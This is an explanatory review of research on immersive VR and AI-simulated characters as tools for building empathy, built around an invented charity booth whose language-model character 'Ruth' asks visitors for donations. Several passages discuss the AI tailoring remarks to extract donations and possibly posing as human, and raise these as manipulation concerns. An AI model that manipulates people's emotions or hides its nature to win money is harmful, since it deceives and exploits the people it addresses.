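# Immersive perspective-taking by AI systems as a tool of moral influence

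## What immersive perspective-taking is and what has to be judged

Immersive perspective-taking uses a headset, a vivid simulation or a conversation with a simulated person to let someone experience another person's life, either as that person or alongside them. Film-makers and aid organisations took it up in the 2010s with virtual reality (VR), in which a headset replaces the user's view of the room with filmed or computer-generated surroundings. They hoped it would change how people judged and acted afterwards. AI systems can now also simulate the people in these experiences.

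In an invented case, a housing charity sets up a booth in a shopping centre and offers passers-by a ten-minute experience of losing their home. The visitor puts on a headset and stands in a small flat. A letter announces a rent rise, a call to the landlord goes badly, and the visitor packs a box with hands that are not their own. The last four minutes take place in a shelter, where a woman named Ruth sits down opposite and explains how she came to be there. Ruth is a fictional character the charity created from interviews with people it has helped. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, plays both her and the landlord and answers whatever the visitor asks. At the end, Ruth asks the visitor to donate ten pounds a month.

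Much of this already has a real counterpart, but Ruth is new. In *Building long-term empathy*, Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues (2018) had people lose their home in VR and then offered them a petition for affordable housing.

### The terms

Perspective-taking means imagining or simulating a situation from another person's point of view. Psychologists ask people to do this in two ways. "Imagine-self" means picturing how you would feel in the other person's place, which is roughly what the visitor does in the flat. "Imagine-other" means picturing how the other person feels, which Ruth's story encourages. In the research that Herrera and colleagues review, both lead to empathy, but imagining yourself in trouble also brings personal distress and a more self-interested motive for helping.

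Productions divide along similar lines. *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* (Canet and Marin-Garcia, 2025), a review of 85 headset studies, separates "being the other" from "being there with the other". The flat is the first kind, a first-person experience. The shelter is the second, a witnessing experience, because the visitor sits beside Ruth and keeps their own identity. Most productions shot with 360-degree cameras are witnessing experiences (28 of 45), while most computer-generated ones are first-person (30 of 39).

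Immersion is how fully a technology surrounds the senses, so a headset is more immersive than a laptop, whoever is using it. Presence is the user's feeling of being in the simulated place. The visitor who steps back when the landlord appears at the door shows presence, despite knowing that the door is in a shopping centre. *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality* also uses the VR researcher Mel Slater's distinction between the illusion of being in a place and the illusion that the events there are really happening. The second depends on a credible scenario, so one odd answer from Ruth could break it even if the visitor still felt they were in the shelter.

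Embodiment is seeing a virtual body from the inside and feeling it as one's own. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* gives it two main components, ownership (these are my hands) and agency (I am moving them). *From Robot to Virtual Doppelganger* adds the sense of being located inside the body, and traces the research back to the rubber hand illusion, in which experimenters touch a person's real hand and a fake one at the same time until the fake hand starts to feel like the person's own. In the charity's flat, embodiment depends on the virtual fingers closing on the box when the visitor's fingers do.

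Empathy has the least settled meaning of these words. Emotional empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feelings, as when the visitor's throat tightens while Ruth describes her first night in the shelter. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks and feels, as when the visitor grasps why Ruth turned down a flat two hours from her daughter's school. *Impact of Aging on Empathy* counts empathic concern, a warm feeling for someone in need, as part of emotional empathy and distinguishes it from becoming upset oneself. *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking* (Stietz, Jauk and colleagues, 2019) instead reserves "empathy" for sharing an emotion and treats understanding other minds as a separate capacity. *To empathize with a group or an individual?* cites a review that found four overlapping aspects in existing definitions.

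So two studies that both report "more empathy" may have measured different things. Of the 28 studies in Canet and Marin-Garcia that looked at particular dimensions of empathy, all measured emotional empathy and only 12 measured cognitive empathy. The evidence that people feel more is therefore much more extensive than the evidence that they understand more.

### Feeling, attitude, intention and behaviour

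The booth can change a visitor in at least four ways, and a change in one is weak evidence of a change in another. The counts below come from Canet and Marin-Garcia, and many of the studies measured more than one outcome.

| Outcome | At the booth | Usual measure | Studies, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling (empathy) | The visitor aches for Ruth | Ratings of one's own emotions, or empathy questionnaires | 57 |
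| Attitude | The visitor stops thinking that homeless people brought it on themselves | Questionnaires, or reaction-time tests of implicit bias | 45 |
| Intention | The visitor says they will give or volunteer | Stated willingness to give money or time | 21 |
| Behaviour | The visitor sets up the monthly payment | Mostly donations of money | 9 |

The last row matters most to a charity, and it has by far the fewest studies. Prosocial behaviour is action taken to benefit others, and questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing it. Herrera and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants helped more than the control group but did not report a stronger intention to help. The opposite result, in which people intend to help but don't, would be worse for the charity.

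Writers can easily move from a claim in one row to a claim in another. *AI-Adaptive Virtual Reality for STEM* (2026) cites a study of teacher trainees whose empathy improved, and in the next sentence credits VR perspective-taking with "lasting changes in attitude and perception". The second sentence shifts from feeling to attitude and adds that the change lasts.

### How to read the numbers

Researchers who want to compare studies with different questionnaires need a common unit. The usual one in this field is Hedges' g, the difference between two group means in units of their standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average), with a correction for small samples:

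g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s, where J ≈ 1 − 3 / (4N − 9)

M₁ and M₂ are the two means, s is the standard deviation pooled over both groups, and N is the total number of people. Suppose 50 visitors rate their concern for homeless people at an average of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and 50 people who only read a leaflet average 4.7, with a pooled standard deviation of 1.25. The raw ratio is 0.40, and the correction barely changes it. With ten people in each group, g would drop to 0.38.

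By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.4 puts the average visitor above about 66% of the leaflet readers, so the two groups overlap heavily. A g for concern cannot be converted into an amount in pounds.

A meta-analysis combines the g values of many studies into one average. How much that average means depends on heterogeneity, the extent to which the studies' true effects differ. I² is the estimated percentage of the variation between results that is not due to chance. Canet and Marin-Garcia treat an I² of 25–50% as moderate and anything above 75% as considerable. Their overall estimate for the 66 studies taken from earlier reviews is a g of 0.44, with an I² of about 83%.

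When I² is high, an average can depend heavily on a few results. The same authors compared headsets with plain text and found a g of 0.45, with an I² of 98%. The result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily have produced it. After they removed three outlying results from two papers, the estimate fell to 0.30, I² fell to about 35%, and the effect became significant. A charity could have learned very little from the first average about the effect of its own booth.

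The choice of comparison group also matters. Comparing visitors with people who did nothing can't separate the headset's effect from the effects of the story, the facts, ten minutes of attention and the novelty. An active control is a comparison group that does something similar but without the ingredient under test. In their second experiment, Herrera and colleagues compared a headset group with three others: one read facts about homelessness, one imagined being homeless with the help of a written narrative, and one went through the simulation on a desktop computer. The charity could use a leaflet group to test whether the experience works better than information. To find out what Ruth contributes, it would need a group that hears the same story from a recorded actor.

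In a preregistered study, the researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. This guards against choosing which outcomes to emphasize after seeing the results. If the booth had no effect and the charity tested twelve unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, it would have a 46% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result.

### Where the hope came from

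Film-maker Chris Milk's 2015 TED talk, *How virtual reality can create the ultimate empathy machine*, gave the field its slogan. He used the phrase for a whole series of his experiments, beginning with an interactive music video on a website, but the talk's title attached it to VR. The talk centred on *Clouds Over Sidra*, an eight-minute film (according to MIT Docubase) that he had made with the United Nations about a 12-year-old Syrian girl in the Za'atari refugee camp in Jordan. Milk had shown it at the World Economic Forum in Davos to people whose decisions, he said, affect millions of lives. He told the TED audience that viewers sit on the same ground as Sidra and so empathise more deeply, and that "we can change minds with this machine".

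*Clouds Over Sidra*, the most famous example of the empathy machine, is a witnessing experience in which the viewer sits with Sidra without taking on her body.

Milk and the UN's Gabo Arora wrote in the World Economic Forum's *How virtual reality makes the world a better place* (2015) that one in six people who watched gave to UNICEF, double the usual rate. Gaudiosi (2016), in *UN Uses Virtual Reality to Raise Awareness and Money*, traced the figure to internal data on street fundraisers who showed passers-by a two-minute version on cheap headsets. The donation rate rose from one in 12 to one in six, and Arora said the average gift increased by 10%.

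These are real donations, which most studies don't measure, but neither account describes a control group. People who agree to put on a stranger's headset in the street may already be more willing to give, and the film keeps them next to the fundraiser for two more minutes, which could also affect donations. Showing the same passers-by the same film on a tablet would have been a fair comparison. Canet and Marin-Garcia call Milk's claim "unsubstantiated", which seems right for 2015.

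### What an AI system can do here

An AI system can build the scene. Milk's team had to take a special camera rig to Jordan, and for most computer-generated experiences someone has had to model each room in game software. Generative models can produce images and voices from a written description, and increasingly whole spaces to walk around in, so a small charity could create a virtual flat and shelter without a studio.

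An AI system can also play the person. In *Does the United Nations need agents?*, Albrecht (2025) built "Ask Amina", an avatar of a refugee in Chad's Metche camp. A language model produces the avatar's answers, drawing on surveys, reports and cultural material. The avatar is mainly for aid workers to question, but Albrecht also suggests using its replies "to quickly make a case to donors", which is close to Ruth's job.

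Amina is on a website, but such a character can also be put in a VR headset. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025) describes a working VR interrogation simulator, tested on 18 people, with characters run by GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old. *How LLMs are Shaping the Future of Virtual Reality* (2025) reports complaints about slow replies and short memory in voice-driven game characters. Either problem could spoil a conversation with Ruth.

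Finally, it can adapt to the user. Milk's music video was an early example. It asked viewers for the address where they grew up and worked pictures of that street into the film, and he saw stronger emotional reactions to it than to his ordinary films. A language model can adapt continuously. According to *Dynamic Multimodal Expression Generation for LLM-Driven Pedagogical Agents* (2026), such models can interpret a user's intentions and situation from several kinds of input and generate dialogue to match. If a visitor mentions having a daughter, Ruth can talk about hers. The same ability would let her answer a sincere question properly, or choose the remark most likely to get the visitor to give ten pounds a month.

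### Two questions

Does the experience change people's behaviour in the long run? A donation at the booth is behaviour, but it comes within a minute of the strongest feeling. Better evidence would be whether the visitor is still donating a year later, or how they respond when the council proposes a shelter on their own street. Most of the research falls well short of that. Canet and Marin-Garcia used only measurements taken immediately after the headset came off, even when studies had later ones, so their averages can't show whether the effects last.

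We must also judge whether the experience is a legitimate way to change conduct. An experience could raise money for years and still be manipulation, meaning influence that works by misleading, exploiting or bypassing a person's judgement. It matters whether the visitor knows that Ruth is an AI and a composite, whether her story is typical of people who lose their homes, and whether her replies serve the visitor's understanding or the charity's income. *Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026) surveyed 1,020 US donors and found that 70% were concerned about AI bots that pose as humans representing a charity.

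Telling the visitor what Ruth is would not answer every objection. *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) describes a workshop on Amina where a participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real refugees can tell their own stories. The charity has met the people whose interviews were used to create Ruth, and could have asked one of them to speak.

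## How the experience is supposed to change people

Whether a real speaker could do Ruth's job depends on how the booth would change visitors' minds. If visitors mostly lack facts about homelessness, a leaflet or someone who has lived in a shelter can supply them. The headset is worth its cost only if it does something that a good account can't. Researchers have proposed four main ways the experience could change people, and the charity could expect different results from each.

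### Four routes

The best-known explanation relies on presence, the feeling of being inside the simulated scene. A visitor wearing a headset in a shopping centre starts to respond to a virtual flat as a place and to the landlord's call as a real event. The visitor feels fear or sadness, much as they would if it happened at home, and this is supposed to turn into concern for people who are really in that situation. *VR content and its prosocial impact* (2023), a systematic review, lists the elements of presence as the illusion of place, plausibility and a virtual body. The shift from fear to concern is doubtful, because a frightened visitor may only want the fear to stop.

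Another route depends on the visitor coming to feel that the virtual body is their own. Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016), in *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, explain how this might work for race. In their account, years of media coverage have led many people to associate "Black" with bad things, while most people associate "me" with good things. Spending a few minutes in a Black body links "me" with "Black", and some of the good feeling about oneself spreads to the group. They argue that this happens without the visitor's awareness and that nobody comes to believe their body has really changed. The visitor doesn't have to feel sorry for anyone either. Banakou, Beacco and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias*, wrote that they did not need the concept of empathy to explain such results.

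A headset might also reduce the effort of taking another person's perspective. Hasler, Spanlang and Slater (2017), in *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias*, point out that imagining another person's life takes mental imagery, concentration and willingness to try. The headset supplies the images, so it should help most with people who would not otherwise try.

Finally, the experience may correct a false belief. For example, a visitor who blames homeless people for being homeless might watch a tenant lose a flat because the rent went up. Cogburn, Bailenson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring racism in immersive virtual reality*, found a similar effect among white, liberal students. Those who experienced racism in VR reported more awareness of structural inequality and a stronger general tendency to empathise than a control group did. After both groups took a 14-week anti-racism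 course, they no longer differed significantly. Perhaps the course taught the control group what the others had learned in VR, which would fit the idea that the experience changes people by informing them. The effect of the VR experience could also have faded.

### Making a virtual body feel like one's own

Researchers extended the rubber hand illusion to the whole body. Banakou and colleagues recounted in 2016 how Petkova and Ehrsson fixed cameras to a mannequin's head and sent the images to a headset, so that people who looked down saw the mannequin's torso in place of their own. When an experimenter touched both bodies at the same time, people felt the mannequin's body as theirs. The feeling was weaker when the touches were out of sync. VR researchers also recreated the hand illusion. *Virtual reality for the rehabilitation and prevention of intimate partner violence* describes an early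 test in which participants saw a virtual arm coming out of their shoulder, and a virtual ball tapped it whenever the experimenter tapped their real, hidden hand.

The experiments on race mostly use movement instead of touch. The participant wears a suit or a few trackers, and software moves the virtual limbs to match the real ones. Seeing the virtual body from a first-person view seems to contribute most to the illusion, and matching the participant's movements strengthens it. A virtual mirror shows participants what they can't see by looking down, especially a face that moves when they do.

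A virtual body's appearance has surprisingly little effect on whether people feel it is their own. Men have reported feeling this way about the body of a young girl. An explanation from 2016 is that people have always seen their own body when they looked down, and the headset shows them no other body that could be theirs. The position has to be plausible, though. People don't feel that a rubber hand is theirs when it is turned to an impossible angle.

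Researchers usually measure ownership with a questionnaire. Participants rate, from −3 to 3, how far the body they saw felt like their own. They also rate odd statements, such as "I felt as if I had two bodies", because someone who agrees with both kinds may just tend to agree with everything. Researchers also use less direct measures. People in the rubber hand illusion judge their real hand to be closer to the fake one than it is, and people who feel that a virtual body is their own tend to sweat more or have a slower heartbeat when something attacks it.

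### White participants in a Black body

Nearly all of the research on race relies on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort faces and words with two keys. In one block, Black faces share a key with unpleasant words and white faces share one with pleasant words. In the other block the pairing is reversed. The score is

D = (M₂ − M₁) / s

where M₁ is the person's average response time in the first of these blocks, M₂ is the average in the reversed block, and s is the standard deviation of their response times across both. Errors add a time penalty. Someone who averages 750 milliseconds with the stereotyped pairing and 900 with the reverse, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 0.5. Scores run from −2 to 2. Researchers call 0.15 a slight preference for white people, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one.

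In *Putting Yourself in the Skin of a Black Avatar* (2013), Peck, Seinfeld and colleagues tested this on 60 light-skinned women in Barcelona, split into four groups of 15. Three groups had a virtual body that moved with them, which was light-skinned for one group, dark-skinned for another and purple for the third. The fourth group saw no body when they looked down, and the dark-skinned figure they saw in the mirror moved independently of them. The women spent five minutes moving and looking around. Then 12 virtual women, half of them dark-skinned, walked past one at a time over six and a half minutes. Participants took the Implicit Association Test (IAT) at least three days before the session and again at the end, still in the headset.

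Bias fell by about 0.19 among women in the dark-skinned body and rose by about 0.05 among those in the light-skinned one, after an adjustment for how nervous they had felt when the figures approached. The difference between those two groups was still significant without the adjustment (p = 0.033). The other comparisons are much weaker. The dark-skinned body did not reduce bias significantly more than the figure in the mirror (p = 0.24) until the researchers adjusted for nervousness, whose importance they say was unexpected. Preregistration is meant to guard against adjustments of that kind. Changes in the purple group varied so widely that the researchers did not think its average worth comparing. The abstract says the dark-skinned body reduced bias more than all three alternatives, but the evidence is solid only for the comparison with the light-skinned body, which had 15 women in each group.

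In a 2016 study by Banakou and colleagues, sixty women in a Black or a white virtual body followed a virtual Tai Chi teacher for ten minutes in one, two or three sessions. They took the IAT a week before the first session and a week after the last. The average score was 0.59 beforehand. Afterwards it was 0.60 for the women who had been in a white body and 0.36 for those who had been in a Black one, which is still a moderate preference for white people. The published means and standard errors give a Hedges' g of about 0.8 for the difference between the two groups, but with only 59 people in the analysis, the data are compatible with anything from roughly 0.2 to 1.3.

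A week is a long time for an effect on this test to last. The 2016 paper cites research by Lai and colleagues that tested 17 ways of reducing implicit bias. Written perspective-taking was among the least effective, and a follow-up found that no intervention's effect lasted for hours or days. Banakou and colleagues treat the results from women who had one session as a replication of the 2013 result, but that group had only ten women in each body, and the laboratory shared a senior researcher with the original study.

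Bias also fell with more sessions whichever body the women had, so some of the drop had nothing to do with having a Black body in VR. The researchers wondered whether the teacher, who looked Asian, had made the women warmer towards other groups in general. They gave another 30 women white bodies and a European-looking teacher, but the change of teacher made no difference.

### When the setting is unpleasant

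The first experiment of this kind had found the opposite. *The influence of racial embodiment on racial bias in immersive virtual environments* (Groom, Bailenson and Nass, 2009) reported more implicit bias in people who had worn a Black avatar than in people who had worn a white one.

Their design differed from the later ones in several ways. According to Peck and colleagues, participants spent only 60 to 75 seconds in the body, which followed only their head movements. They were told to imagine a day in the life of the person they were playing, and they then applied for a job, a situation notorious for racial discrimination. Peck and colleagues blame the job application, but the weak illusion or the role-play could equally be responsible, since all three changed together. *The Effect of VR Avatar Embodiment on Improving Attitudes and Closeness* uses the term "stereotype activation" for the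 general danger that seeing a group member will call up the stereotype instead of weakening it.

In 2020 Banakou and colleagues varied the race of the participant's virtual body and how passersby treated her, and held the rest constant. Ninety-two white women, each in a Black or a white body, stood at a virtual crossroads and waited three minutes for a friend to fetch her phone. About 80 white virtual pedestrians walked by. In the hostile version they scowled, stared at the participant and changed direction to avoid her. In the friendly version they smiled and nodded, and in the neutral version they ignored her.

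Among women in a Black body, bias was 0.09 below the experiment's overall average after the neutral street, 0.20 below it after the friendly street, and 0.11 above it after the hostile street. The researchers' model put the probability that the hostile street left more bias than the neutral one at about 94%, and more than the friendly one at about 99%. Women who had been treated badly in a Black body ended up with about the same bias as women who had been in a white body on the neutral street, so the hostile crowd cancelled the benefit of being in a Black body. The paper's warning that bias can increase goes slightly further than this result, which shows an increase only relative to the neutral and friendly streets.

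Hostility also weakened the illusion of owning the body, but only when the body was white. Ownership averaged 0.31 in that condition, on a scale from −3 to 3, and at least 1.15 in every other condition. The researchers suggest that women in a white body didn't expect hostility and distanced themselves from the body when it was treated that way.

The charity should worry about this result. Its flat, with the rent letter and the bad phone call, is much more like the hostile street than a Tai Chi class. An experience built to show what discrimination or poverty feels like has to be unpleasant, and according to Banakou and colleagues, an unpleasant experience in a borrowed body can strengthen people's association of that body's group with bad things. None of these experiments involved homelessness, so it is only plausible that the booth carries the same risk.

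### Have other laboratories found the same?

In *I can see my virtual body in a mirror*, Marini and Casile (2022) analysed results from 58 white women in Italy who were given a Black or white virtual body. Overall, the body's colour made no significant difference to the change in their racial bias. Among the 24 women who had a virtual mirror, bias fell significantly more in the Black body than in the white one, but there was no significant difference among the 34 who could only look down at themselves. Ownership of the Black body averaged 4.5 with the mirror and 1.6 without it, on a combined scale, so the mirror may have worked by strengthening the illusion that the body was theirs. It may also have kept reminding the women of the body's colour.

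*Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* (Pyasik, Proverbio and Pia, 2023), another Italian study, compared two groups of 16 people, one given a Black virtual body and the other a white one. Average bias fell significantly in the Black-body group, from 0.62 to 0.42. The white-body group's fall, from 0.45 to 0.38, was not significant. The Black-body group still finished with the higher score, and because it had started higher, it had more room to fall by chance. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other also don't establish that the two changes differ.

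The results for gender are worse. *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction* (Tassinari, Aulbach and Jasinskaja-Lahti, 2022) reviews 64 studies of VR and prejudice. One of them, a study of 96 men by Freedman and others, found no improvement in implicit or explicit bias after the men played a woman scientist. In an experiment by Lopez and others, cited in the 2020 crowd paper, men who learned Tai Chi in a woman's body showed more implicit bias against women than men who learned it in a man's. *Virtual Reality and Implicit Bias*, a 2025 preprint about Black and white refugees, also concludes that implicit biases often resist short interventions.

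A larger recent experiment with 262 Americans, summarised in VICTR Lab's *Intergroup contact in VR Publication*, complicates the explanation. Having a stranger's face made people more accepting of virtual humans from another group, but it was a positive encounter that strengthened the overlap they felt between themselves and others. If overlap depends on being treated well, taking on another body may be neither necessary nor sufficient to produce it.

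### What the IAT can say about conduct

The case for using the IAT is that people can censor their answers on a questionnaire. In *The effects of positive and negative intergroup contact in virtual reality*, Tassinari et al. (2024) say that people monitor their explicit attitudes to fit social norms, while implicit attitudes are automatic. Banakou et al. (2016) cited research in which IAT scores predicted eye contact, physical distance and hiring, and predicted social behaviour better than explicit measures did, though they acknowledged that the test was controversial.

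But a score can predict conduct without controlling it, so changing the score may not change the conduct. To show that a virtual body changes conduct, researchers would have to lower people's scores and then observe how they treat someone. None of the experiments with Black bodies described above did this with a real person. Hasler and colleagues came closest. They found that white participants in a Black body unconsciously copied a Black partner's gestures more than a white partner's, but the partners were virtual.

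The IAT is also unreliable for judging any one visitor. In the 2020 crowd experiment, two women whose scores differed by 0.4 before the experience differed by an average of about 0.15 when they were retested roughly a week later, just after it. Their answers to a questionnaire about racial attitudes barely changed, however the crowd behaved. IAT scores also tend to fall when people repeat the test, so a charity that tested visitors before and after the experience, with no comparison group, could easily mistake the effect of practice for a real improvement.

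The test doesn't measure every part of bias. Pyasik and colleagues recorded brain activity while participants read sentences that fitted or violated negative racial stereotypes. A word that doesn't fit its context normally produces a response called the N400 a few hundred milliseconds later. Both groups showed this response to sentences that violated the stereotype. Time in a virtual Black body had apparently changed how quickly people paired faces with pleasant words without making them expect the stereotype any less.

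### Flying, and picking up pens

In *Virtual Superheroes*, Rosenberg, Baughman and Bailenson (2013) observed students' behavior after a virtual reality experience. Half the students flew over a foggy virtual city like Superman, steering with their arms, and half rode over it as helicopter passengers. Within each half, some had to find a diabetic child who needed insulin, while the others just toured the city. Afterwards, the experimenter knocked over a cup of 15 pens as if by accident, and three coders later timed each student's response from video.

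On average, the 30 flyers took about 2.2 seconds to get up and help, and the 30 passengers took about 6.5. Flyers also picked up more pens, 13.6 compared with 11.5. Six people, all passengers, didn't help at all. The researchers recorded their helping time as the time the experimenter took to clear up alone, and the very wide spread in the passengers' times suggests that these six people account for most of the difference in average time.

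Saving the child had no effect on how much participants helped afterward. This counts against the view that an experience changes people through its moral content, although the researchers note that the rescue may not have been vivid enough, since participants never handed over the insulin. Presence does not explain the helping either, because its correlations with how quickly participants helped and how many pens they picked up were close to zero. Participants who flew did not report a stronger general intention to help.

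The effect on behaviour was real, but it comes from one small sample and has at least three possible causes. The researchers favour the explanation that flying brought superheroes to mind, and with them the idea of helping. If so, the headset may be unnecessary. *Heroic Helping* (Van Tongeren, Hibbard and colleagues, 2018) found that people who had seen a superhero poster helped an experimenter with a tedious task more than people who had seen a bicycle poster. The flyers may also have helped more because they had been active. They steered, while one passenger remarked that the pilot "really did all the work". Finally, the experimenter, who spilled the pens and then competed with participants to pick them up, may have known who had flown, which could have affected the result. The researchers hadn't ensured otherwise.

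### What each route predicts

The charity could learn which route its booth depends on by removing or replacing one part of the experience at a time and comparing people's donations as well as their feelings.

| Route | Comparison to run | What should happen if the route is right |
|---|---|---|
| Presence and feeling | The same flat on a tablet | Tablet visitors feel less and give less. Among headset users, those who felt most present give most |
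| A body felt as one's own | Virtual hands that move out of step with the visitor's | The effect shrinks, though the story and pictures are the same |
| Less effort | No headset, and a request to imagine losing one's home | The headset's advantage is largest among people who imagine poorly or don't want to try |
| Corrected beliefs | A leaflet with the same facts | The leaflet does about as well, and mainly changes people who had the facts wrong |

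The presence route also predicts more emotional empathy than cognitive empathy. Canet and Marin-Garcia found this pattern, and they suggest that cognitive empathy needs longer and more embodied engagement. The body route also predicts that people who think well of themselves should change most, because they have more good feeling to pass on. Banakou and colleagues tried to test this in 2020, but nearly all their participants had normal or high self-esteem, so the test was uninformative.

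The preregistered experiment *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* measured empathy before and after the headset session, and only then had people play games that tested their generosity. This order makes it possible to check whether the people whose empathy rose were the ones who were more generous. A charity that asks about feelings after the donation can't check this, because people who have just given money may report feelings to match.

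The body route predicts nothing for the shelter scene, because the visitor is no longer in someone else's body and Ruth is sitting opposite. If visitors who see only the shelter scene give as much as those who also experience losing the flat, then being in another person's body has added nothing to donations.

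## What a headset experience changes straight away

Few researchers have separated the parts of an experience in that way. Most have asked whether people feel, think or act differently just after the headset comes off, and there are now enough of these studies to average their results. Canet and Marin-Garcia pooled the largest set, 85 studies with 11,746 participants.

The 66 studies from earlier reviews have an average g of 0.44, and the 19 newer ones, mostly from 2023 and 2024, average 0.36. Both averages are statistically significant, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Overall figures in earlier meta-analyses range from 0.21 to 0.46, but these reviews drew on many of the same articles, so their results are not independent.

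Results vary far more between individual studies than between the two averages. I² is about 83% in the older set and 86% in the newer one. With that much heterogeneity, a rough calculation for studies of typical size gives true effects ranging from about −0.3, a slight backfire, to about 1.2, a very large effect, depending on the experience. A charity therefore can't count on its own booth achieving the average of 0.44.

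The average also combines studies that tested different things. In 41, researchers compared a headset with a less immersive version of the material, and in eight they compared it with ordinary perspective-taking. Another 20 varied something else, often inside the headset, such as the colour of the virtual body. Most of the rest only measured the same people before and after, so their results can't show how much of any change was due to the headset.

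### Feelings move more than behaviour

Canet and Marin-Garcia also averaged each kind of outcome separately.

| Outcome | Hedges' g | Studies | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.48 | 57 | 94% |
| Intention | 0.47 | 21 | 95% |
| Attitude | 0.38 | 45 | 68% |
| Felt closeness to the other person | 0.28 | 13 | 65% |
| Behaviour | 0.14 | 9 | 22% |

After a headset experience, people feel more and promise more than the comparison group, but do only slightly more. The differences between the rows are not statistically significant, so the ranking could change with more data. The estimate of the average effect on behaviour is fairly precise, though. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.02 to 0.26, and even 0.26 is a small effect.

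The behaviour average of 0.14 is puzzling, though. Canet and Marin-Garcia list 11 studies that measured behaviour, but the average covers only nine. They also averaged four first-person studies of behaviour separately, and those results vary widely (g = 0.31, I² = 96%). Results that far apart would raise the I² of any pool that included them. At least one of the extreme results is probably missing from the 0.14 average, or was entered in a different form.

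The charity might also want to know whether the flat or the shelter has the larger effect. The average effect on intention was 0.72 for filmed witnessing experiences and 0.01 for computer-generated first-person ones. The subject may explain this gap as well as the viewpoint does, because seven of the ten witnessing studies were about refugees, while the first-person group includes two studies about homeless people and two about old people. Across all outcomes, Canet and Marin-Garcia found no significant difference between the types of experience.

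### Who is watching, and whom they see

About half the studies used students aged 18 to 25, and their average effect is 0.42. Nine studies recruited from the general public, and their average effect is 0.29, which is not statistically significant.

Nobody knows yet whether headsets work with the general public. The published figures imply a confidence interval from about −0.2 to almost 0.8, so the effect could be a mild backfire or much larger than the students'. The charity can't use the student figure as a substitute.

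The most worrying result is that the effect varies with the subject of the experience. Nine studies dealt with people whom viewers may blame for their own hardship: five on homelessness, three on drug or alcohol use and one on transgender people. Their average effect is 0.09, with an I² of zero and a confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.20. Experiences about migration, racism and refugees have an average effect of 0.53, and the difference between the two groups is statistically significant, which is rare in this analysis. Canet and Marin-Garcia suggest that viewers sympathise less when they think someone brought the trouble on themselves.

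That explanation is plausible, but the nine studies are poorly suited to testing it. The two on binge drinking measured attitudes to drinking and drink-driving, not sympathy for drinkers. Seven of the nine also compared the headset with a screen, a text or ordinary perspective-taking. The near-zero average therefore mostly means that the headset had little more effect than other ways of presenting the subject, which could still have moved people in every version. But 14 of the 17 refugee studies used similar comparisons, and the refugee average is 0.56, so strict comparisons can't fully explain the near-zero result.

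For the charity, 0.09 is a better starting guess than 0.44. The booth might do better if it addresses blame directly. In the flat, the visitor sees the rent increase before the packing, which at least puts the cause outside the tenant. The charity would have to test whether that is enough.

### Compared with what?

Whether the headset works depends on what people would otherwise have watched, read or imagined. The averages below are from Canet and Marin-Garcia, with approximate confidence intervals calculated from their p-values.

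| The headset compared with | Hedges' g | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary screen | 0.53 | 0.14 to 0.92 |
| A screen on which viewers can look around in 360 degrees | 0.28 | −0.04 to 0.60 |
| Text | 0.45 | −0.67 to 1.57 |
| Ordinary perspective-taking, by imagining or with a written story | 0.31 | −0.11 to 0.73 |

Only the first comparison is statistically significant, but its interval is probably too narrow, because the 31 results came from 21 experiments and some results describe the same participants.

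Besides being more immersive than an ordinary screen, a headset lets viewers look around, which makes the film more novel and gives them something to do. When screen viewers can turn the picture with a mouse, part of that difference disappears, and the headset's average advantage falls to 0.28. The drop may be due to chance, because the two intervals overlap widely. If it is real, some of the headset's apparent advantage comes from being able to look around, which a tablet also allows.

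The comparison with text was the only one whose average depended on a few outliers. The most extreme came from a VR simulation of school bullying by Liu and others, where people who read the story reported far more empathy than people who wore the headset (g = −3.26). Headset users never saw the victim, who was shut inside a toilet cubicle, while readers could picture the victim for themselves. Removing this study alone raises the average to 0.85, but removing the other outliers as well lowers it to 0.30. A headset shows only what the simulation's makers have put in, and a viewer who can look anywhere can also miss the important part.

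Across eight studies, researchers have not shown that a headset does better than ordinary perspective-taking, such as closing your eyes and imagining losing your home, which costs nothing. An earlier meta-analysis, *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy* (Martingano, Hererra and Konrath, 2021), pooled 43 studies with 5,644 participants and found VR no more effective at raising empathy than reading about people and imagining their experiences. Neither result proves that the methods are equal, and the interval in the table would still allow a headset advantage of 0.7.

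Studies also disagree about whether cheap viewers work as well as proper headsets. Martingano and colleagues found that more immersive systems raised empathy no more than cardboard viewers that hold a phone. Canet and Marin-Garcia compared both kinds of device with screens and found a significant average effect for proper headsets (0.44) but not for cardboard viewers (0.15). They therefore question an earlier meta-analysis by Ma and others, which recommended cardboard viewers for large audiences because the viewers cost little.

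The charity should choose the comparison that matches its decision. If it already has the film and is deciding whether to buy headsets, it should compare them with a tablet that lets visitors look around the scene. Comparing the booth with an empty stall would help it decide whether to have an appeal at all.

### Which kind of empathy?

Reviewers have disagreed for years about whether VR makes people feel for others or understand them. Martingano and colleagues found that VR improved emotional empathy but not cognitive empathy. *Virtual Reality as a Medium to Elicit Empathy*, by Ventura, Badenes-Ribera and colleagues, and a larger 2024 meta-analysis by Lee and others are usually read as supporting the other view, that VR helps people understand others.

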